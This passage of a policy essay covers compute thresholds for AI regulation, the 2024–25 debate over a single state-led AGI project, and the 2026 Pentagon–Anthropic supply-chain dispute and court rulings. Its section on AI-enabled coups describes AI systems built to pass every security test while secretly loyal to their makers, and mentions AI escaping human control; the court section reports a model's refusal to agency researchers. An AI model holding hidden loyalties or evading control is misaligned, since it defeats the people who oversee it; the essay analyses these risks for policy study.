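The six is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token of text. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

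A model with 500 billion parameters (5×10^11) might be trained on 30 trillion tokens of text (3×10^13). Multiplying these numbers gives 1.5×10^25, and six times that is 9×10^25, or 90% of the threshold.

The developer knows both inputs before it starts, so it can tell the government in advance whether a run will exceed the threshold. Officials can also check the claim. If the developer ran a cluster of the size that Biden's order covered at 40% of its theoretical maximum, the run would take about 26 days, so a claim to have finished in three would not be believable. The best argument for compute thresholds is that they give advance warning, which no test of the finished model can do.

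If the developer trains the same model on a little over 33.3 trillion tokens, about 11% more than planned, its training compute crosses 10^26 operations and the model becomes reportable under the order, or controlled under the rule. The model's abilities don't change sharply at that point, so a developer who would rather avoid the paperwork can stop at 33 trillion tokens and lose very little.

Any numerical threshold treats nearly identical models on either side of it differently, but the improving efficiency that Sastry and colleagues warned about is a worse problem. If someone finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, the example falls from 9×10^25 operations to 4.5×10^25. After three such halvings, an equally dangerous model would take about 1.1×10^25 operations, roughly a ninth of the threshold.

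The Chinese lab DeepSeek provided a real example almost immediately. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so for V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens it gives about 3.3×10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, on V3 with comparatively little further training, and published the weights on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. If the company's own claim is even roughly right, a rival to one of the best American models of the time used far too little training compute to fall under 4E091, and its open weights would have exempted it anyway.

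The threshold also excludes computation after training. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 500-billion-parameter model needs around 10^12 operations per token. A short reply of 500 tokens takes 5×10^14 operations. If the user lets the model reason for 50,000 tokens in each of twenty attempts and keeps the best answer, the total rises to 10^18, or two thousand times as much. That answer may be much better, but the training figure is still 9×10^25.

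Muennighoff and colleagues tested a small version of this in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They took an existing open model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further on just 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning copied from a Google model. They then lengthened the model's reasoning by preventing it from ending where it otherwise would have. This raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 50% to 57% without further training. A seven-point gain on one mathematics test does not prove that a small model can be made dangerous this way, but it does show that ability can increase after the last point at which the threshold could have caught the model. The 1,000 copied examples also show how little data is needed to transfer some ability from another developer's model.

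The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 operations with models that are unremarkable by then. Biden set a much lower threshold for biological models, acknowledging that an operation used to train on gene sequences may matter more than one used to train on web pages. No single threshold can account for such differences across every subject.

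Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because lowering it catches more harmless models and raising it misses more of the efficient models. But the harm from a mistake depends on what the threshold triggers. If it only triggers a report, the developer of a harmless model has some extra paperwork, and the test results in the report help officials judge which models deserve a closer look. If it triggers an export licence requirement, as under 4E091, the same mistake can lose a company its foreign business while a more efficient competitor needs no licence. The 10^26 threshold was therefore much easier to justify in Biden's order than in the export rule, and the order, unlike the rule, told officials to keep revising it. When the Trump administration returned to the subject in June 2026, it chose a threshold based on what a model can do in cyberspace.

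## The argument over a single state-led AI project, 2024 and 2025

While officials were writing reporting requirements and export rules, people in and around the AI industry were arguing over whether the US government should gather the leading American labs into one project under its own direction, as it had gathered atomic physicists during the Second World War. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do all intellectual work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

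### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the labs to agree to merge, more or less voluntarily. He thinks this could happen without nationalisation, with the labs working for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or forming a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He calls his main claim descriptive, but he also argues at length that no other approach would be sane.

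The idea reached Congress five months later. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, asked for the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the highest priority that government orders can have under the Defense Production Act. Neither measure requires the labs to merge or the state to own anything. The Manhattan Project put the work under Army command, so the commission's comparison implies much more state control than its two measures would deliver.

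Other papers addressed how to carry out such a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) came out of a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project, which it admits would not be easy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes a project under direct government control and proposes seven safety features for it.

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for a single state-led project, and it depends on separate claims about military value, theft, commercial pressure and command. A reader can accept all of these claims and still doubt that together they justify a single project.

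### Would superintelligence decide a war?

Aschenbrenner's military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* rests on the speed of research. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, which might achieve a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, if better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles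 before launch.

The argument depends almost entirely on how much AI is assumed to speed up research. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, a two-year lead equals twenty years of ordinary progress, which is about the gap in the Gulf War. The same lead equals only six years if AI triples the pace of research, and armies with gaps of that size fight on fairly even terms. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage would survive them. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that Aschenbrenner's claims about how soon AGI would arrive rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

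People also mean different things by "decisive". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of "robust military superiority", a much weaker standard. Military superiority is a reason for states to buy AI for their armed forces, as they buy aircraft. The argument that everything depends on one race, and that the state must therefore run it, is plausible only if the advantage at stake is close to the one Bostrom defined.

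Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration to change minds in Washington, and one of his examples was AI hacking critical systems on its own. That was a good guess, since cyber capability brought the security agencies in during 2026. But finding software vulnerabilities takes far less capability than disarming a nuclear power, so the events of 2026 support his account of how governments react much more than his account of what superintelligence could do.

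### Theft, and whether merging prevents it

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguishes the theft of model weights from the theft of what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that make training work. He concedes that stolen GPT-4 weights would not help China much. He worries about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to catch up and keep advancing. He thought protecting the algorithmic secrets was already urgent in 2024, since having them could be worth a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. Thousands of employees had access to them, although only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

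Aschenbrenner accepts that private firms can keep secrets. Quantitative trading firms, for example, protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he doubts that private firms could resist a state, citing an unnamed security expert. The expert estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority. Bringing the probability down to single digits would, in the expert's view, more or less require a government project. The measures Aschenbrenner has in mind include data centres with no connection to outside networks, staff with security clearances working in sealed rooms, and constant test attacks by the NSA.

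He also explains that the labs had not done more already because security that slows a lab by 10% puts it at a disadvantage against its competitors. Yet the country would be far better off with labs that run at 90% speed and keep their secrets than with labs that run at full speed and lose them all. This seems right, but it supports imposing the same security on every lab, which the government could do without merging any of them.

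In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reply that they see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, though they say they are not security experts. A single project would have fewer security systems for attackers to break and more money to spend on each. But some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, however many organisations they belong to, and a very large project could have more of these weaknesses than several smaller ones combined. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be stronger. They conclude that merging the projects would probably keep the model weights from weaker thieves, but they cannot tell whether it would keep them from China, which has both the means and the strongest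 motive to steal them.

The wartime precedent doesn't establish that physically isolating the labs would protect their secrets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) recalls that Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, appeared on no map and that families arrived there under code names, and argues that protecting AI weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. Soviet intelligence still had sources inside Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Algorithmic secrets resemble what Fuchs passed on. RAND, in a later report on protecting them, observes that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, and are far harder to contain than weights.

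*America's Superintelligence Project* calls all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Neither this claim nor Jacob Coxon's similar one has been proven. The best-documented complaint of theft concerns distillation. A sealed government project would have prevented distillation, but only because it would have had no customers.

### A model of the race

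The idea that competition makes developers careless has a mathematical version, which is older than any of today's chatbots. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model needs only a few more quantities:

- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- *s* is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
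- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The maximum skill a team can have, µ, determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, skilled teams win regardless of their safety precautions. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

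Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position, choose the same *s*, and win with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the trim brings an expected gain of ε*se*/µ. It also brings a loss of ε/*n*, which is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop trimming when gain and loss are equal:

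*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*)

If that comes to 1 or more, everyone takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

In the paper's model, with µ and *e* both at 1, five teams each choose *s* = 1/5 and the chance of disaster is 80%, while two teams each choose *s* = 1/2 and the chance falls to 50%. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not predictions about real labs, but they show why Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

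Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams knows its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, and in this example it is also 67% if both teams know everything. The advice about merging also has an exception. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones gamble, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula gives a risk of about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

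All of this assumes that safety slows a team down. In a discussion of the paper on *AI arms race*, another LessWrong page, a reader objected that systems need some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Hadshar and Davidson also think competition can raise safety standards, because rivals have reasons to expose each other's faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. But Amodei, who runs one of the competing labs, asked for regulation in June 2026, which suggests that the market did not already reward enough caution.

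### Merging the labs while China stays in the race

An American merger cannot reduce the number of teams to one. It removes the competition between American labs and leaves the competition with China, where enmity is presumably greatest. The same formula shows how much depends on that, with µ at 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability:

| Who is racing | Enmity | Precautions chosen | Chance of disaster |
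|---|---|---|---|
| Three American labs, one Chinese | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| One American project, one Chinese | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| One American project, one Chinese | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| One American project, one Chinese | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The merger removes the danger completely if enmity does not change, but it achieves nothing if Beijing and Washington each come to see the other's success as being as bad as a catastrophe. A programme that Congress has officially dedicated to racing seems more likely to raise enmity than lower it.

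The model draws every team's capability from the same range, so it omits an advantage that supporters of a merger care about. A merged project would have everybody's chips and most of the best researchers, and so perhaps a longer lead. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's precautions equal its lead over the next team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.2 gives precautions of 0.2, and a lead of 0.8 gives 0.8. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that with a two-year lead the United States could pause for six months to check that a system was safe, whereas with a two-month lead it would have no margin.

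Hadshar and Davidson see one clear reason to think merging would lengthen the lead, the pooled computing power, and several reasons to doubt it. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might centralise in response, and might do it better. It might also try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even a long lead might go unused, because a government that had justified the project as a way of beating China would find it politically hard to pause for testing.

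The lead that such a project would have protected was also less secure than it looked. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs, though he warned against complacency. Seven months later DeepSeek released R1, which it said matched OpenAI's o1.

### Who should command it

Aschenbrenner's remaining argument, which doesn't depend on China, is about legitimacy. Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon, leaving it with a company means trusting the chief executive not to use it against the state, and trusting unvetted employees. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of long-tested institutions. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries. The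 special governance structures of AI labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. He wants more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, which neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about, and suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials.

The weak point in this argument is that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check in several ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The people who build the systems could make military robots that pass every security test but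 are secretly loyal to them. Or a few officials could reserve the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design for themselves, and gather power until they were ready to act. An interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), adds that elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their own power without a military coup.

If they are right, the institutions that Aschenbrenner trusts have worked partly because governments needed human cooperation to act. His plan would give the government control of superintelligence, which would remove that need.

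Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects as likely as heads of state and military officials to stage such a coup, so their argument doesn't vindicate private control or refute Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives. To prevent anyone from having sole access, they recommend that labs share frontier systems with several parties and search those systems for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible under a single project.

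Concentration of power is also the deciding concern for Hadshar and Davidson. They argue that a single project would have no competitor able to recognise and expose misconduct, little reason to sell its best systems, and a much closer relationship with the White House, because the president's attention would no longer be divided among several companies. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many firms adapt and sell its models. But these would only be policies, which the project could drop, whereas a company facing competitors has to offer good products or lose customers. Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain. That view depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept the rest of their argument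 and still prefer a single project.

Aschenbrenner wanted government control "regardless of the Administration", and expected Congress to be involved because of the sums required. In 2026 the executive branch took considerable control without any new statute, through a letter, a supply chain designation and an order with a secret threshold. Executive control turned out to be easy to establish without democratic control. However, the labs were still separate companies and could refuse a contract or go to court, which a division of a government project could not do.

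### Sabotage as deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, raised a different objection to the Manhattan Project idea. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one country tried to build a weapon that could dominate its rivals, those rivals would sabotage it.

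The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government watching a rival approach superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will either keep control and dictate terms, or lose control and endanger everybody. Both outcomes threaten the watching government's survival, so it has a strong reason to intervene. Its options escalate from spying and quietly corrupting a training run to open cyberattacks on power supplies and missile strikes on data centres. Since each side knows that the other can do this, neither should gain by trying for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the standoff more stable by telling each other what they would not tolerate, building data centres away from cities, and agreeing on forms of inspection.

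On this view, a state project is a particularly provocative way to build AI. Commercial labs also train large models, but they have obvious civilian reasons to do so. A national project with the declared aim of winning signals a military purpose. It may also concentrate the best chips and researchers in fewer places, leaving no second lab to carry on if an attack succeeds.

Aschenbrenner had seen the same danger. In a footnote to *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy's lead became permanent. He proposed building a clear lead first and then offering China a deal, so that it would have something to gain by not attacking. But the losing side has the most reason to strike before the lead is clear, and so before China is offered a deal.

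The main replies to MAIM question whether the threat would work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody knows which training run will produce superintelligence, and the decisive advance might be an algorithm that satellites cannot detect. A government may therefore act too late if it waits for certainty, or attack a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. Sabotage may also achieve little, because developers can spread training over several sites and keep copies of the weights. Destroying a data centre might delay them by only months. Missile strikes on American or Chinese territory could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

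MAIM also differs from Cold War deterrence in when a government has to act. A country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, which made attacking pointless. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to. This gives both sides a reason to move early. Aschenbrenner thinks a similar problem rules out treaties. The arms control of the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more gained nothing. But if months of secret work on AI could be decisive, a country would benefit from cheating.

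MAIM therefore depends on whether a rival can detect a bid for superintelligence and stop it in time. The hostile acts that American companies and agencies complained about in 2026 were attempts to copy models, not to destroy them. That is weak evidence, because nobody has yet finished the race to superintelligence. It does complicate the argument about theft, because a country that can copy its rival's best work has less need to destroy it, and perfect security at a national project would remove that milder option.

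### Whether a merger has to come anyway

Many supporters of a single project say that it is inevitable, so it should start early and be well planned. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an inevitable project should be well planned, but they don't think a single project is inevitable. Rising costs favor fewer developers but may not reduce the number to one. If revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, two projects could split the market and both make a profit. Antitrust law also works against monopoly. If one lab began to pull ahead, regulators could require it to offer cheap access to systems nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

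The Manhattan Project needed public money because no company would have paid for a bomb, whereas AI has attracted private funding. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost 0.4% of American output at their peak, which would now be about $100 billion a year. Stargate, a private data-centre venture, had commitments of roughly that size. Since private money is available, a government that wanted to lead AI development would have to justify its role by its authority and security expertise.

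Hadshar and Davidson also point out that heavy government involvement doesn't require a merger, since governments can also use defence contracts and partnerships. Events so far in 2026 support this. The national security state got involved at about the time Aschenbrenner predicted, but it imposed licences, reviews and contract terms on companies that kept competing. His forecast runs to 2028, so the joint project he predicted could still happen.

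There are many options between a single project and unregulated competition, and Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. A central project could limit itself to safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could do everything themselves but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. This licence to train would deal with careless racing at home without giving anyone a monopoly.

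Neither design gives other countries a say. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project that several governments would run together, though the group no longer plans to pursue most of that work. One version, which Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss on Forethought's podcast, follows the model of Intelsat, the American-led consortium of governments that began running communications satellites in the 1960s, and so treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon. The project would need voting rules that Washington would accept and that would still give its partners reason to join. Those rules could matter enormously, because Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI would become a world government without anyone deciding that it should.

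## Buying power as control: the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

As a customer, the Pentagon could put pressure on an AI lab without owning it. In early 2026 it told Anthropic to drop its last limits on military use of Claude, and the company refused. The government could have just switched suppliers, but it also declared Anthropic a risk to national security. By the autumn, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the declaration was lawful.

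### From a contract term to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the facts it sets out were mostly undisputed. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a dedicated version, Claude Gov. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract; Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of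 enforcing the policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department wanted to replace every usage restriction with a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

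Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the Pentagon and Anthropic largely agreed on what the military should do with Claude. They disagreed about whether a supplier could write the limits into a contract or the law should be the only limit.

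Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

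The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. On the morning of 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

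OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the contract, told his staff in a memorandum later published by a news site that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Under Hegseth's January instruction, any lab signing a new contract would have had to accept the lawful-use clause, whatever technical safeguards it also kept. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

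### Two statutes with the same label

Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws at once. The laws define the term differently, and the outcome in court depended heavily on that difference.

Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers might plant malicious code in military systems. The Secretary of Defense can use it to exclude a supplier from "national security systems", such as those for intelligence, weapons or command of forces. It covers only the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The secretary must first consult officials and obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. He must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered.

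The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Agencies can apply the statute to prime contractors and subcontractors, but a contractor must remove the excluded product only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

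| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Secretary of Defense | Executive agencies generally |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Who has to comply | Contractors and subcontractors supplying national security systems | Contractors and subcontractors that receive written direction |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
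| Position in November 2026 | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

Neither statute regulates Anthropic's ordinary customers. A defence contractor barred from using Claude on a missile project could still use it to write marketing copy. Hegseth's post of 27 February forbade that too, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised such a ban.

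### What the Defense Production Act could have required

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided what the Act lets the government require of an AI lab. The Act's power to make a company accept government orders and fill them first is suited to shortages. If Anthropic had too little computing capacity for all its customers, the government could plausibly have required it to serve the Pentagon first.

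The terms of supply are a harder question. The Commerce Department's rules for these priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that a policy negotiated separately for the military was not regularly established.

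Removing the two exclusions from the contract would not have required changing the model, because nothing in the software enforced them. But supplying a Claude that never refuses a lawful military request would have required Anthropic to train a replacement, because, according to its undisputed evidence, nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software. It is doubtful that the power to reorder a company's deliveries extends to making it design a new product. The act also excludes employment contracts from its priority power, so it could not have stopped engineers from resigning in protest.

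Judge Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case, because invoking the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and an army has more reason to worry about an unreliable supplier when it depends on it. But it would be very odd to force a company to supply software that you believed it was planning to sabotage.

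### The courts

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2010 statute. She expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. A government lawyer had told her that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it objected to an operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

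On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. But they considered "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company less serious than having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. MeriTalk explained that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that Anthropic could keep working with other agencies.

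The same three judges heard full argument on 19 May. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) also reports that the government's lawyer said Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the military did not have to buy Claude if it did not meet the military's needs.

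In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found for Anthropic on nearly everything. Michael had warned in his memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government had dropped that claim by the time of the ruling. Anthropic had shown that a deployed model stays fixed, that the company cannot access it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models.

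Lin found that distrust of an outspoken supplier did not meet a definition that requires an adversary and sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available without any sign that he had considered one. The government acted without giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond, which violated the company's right to due process.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against protected speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can then respond that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The Pentagon said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. Lin did not believe this. The department had accepted the exclusions for two years and had not mentioned a supply chain risk until the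 disagreement became public. Michael's memorandum also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

Anthropic remained blacklisted despite this ruling, because Lin had no authority over the designation in the D.C. Circuit. Michael said the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

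On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 statute does not require hostile intent. The possibility that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations was sufficient, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The majority found that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory procedures, but held that this did not affect the outcome. It also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

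The majority relied partly on two incidents that the California ruling presents as much less alarming. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic asserted a potential operation would break its terms. Lin recorded that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed executive talking to a software vendor had questioned one use of Claude, and Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the court for counting the first incident even though Anthropic had resolved it.

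The different wording of the two statutes explains why Anthropic could be a supply chain risk under one and not the other, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. Both courts looked at the same posts and memorandum, and one found that the government was punishing criticism while the other found that it was responding to a rejected clause. Anthropic's public criticism and its refusal came in the same week, which makes them hard to separate. I think the breadth of the February orders is the best evidence for Lin's reading, because a buyer worried only about a clause has no reason to ban its contractors' unrelated business. But Lin was reviewing those orders directly, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower one.

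On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it likely to succeed because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

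### Memorandum 11

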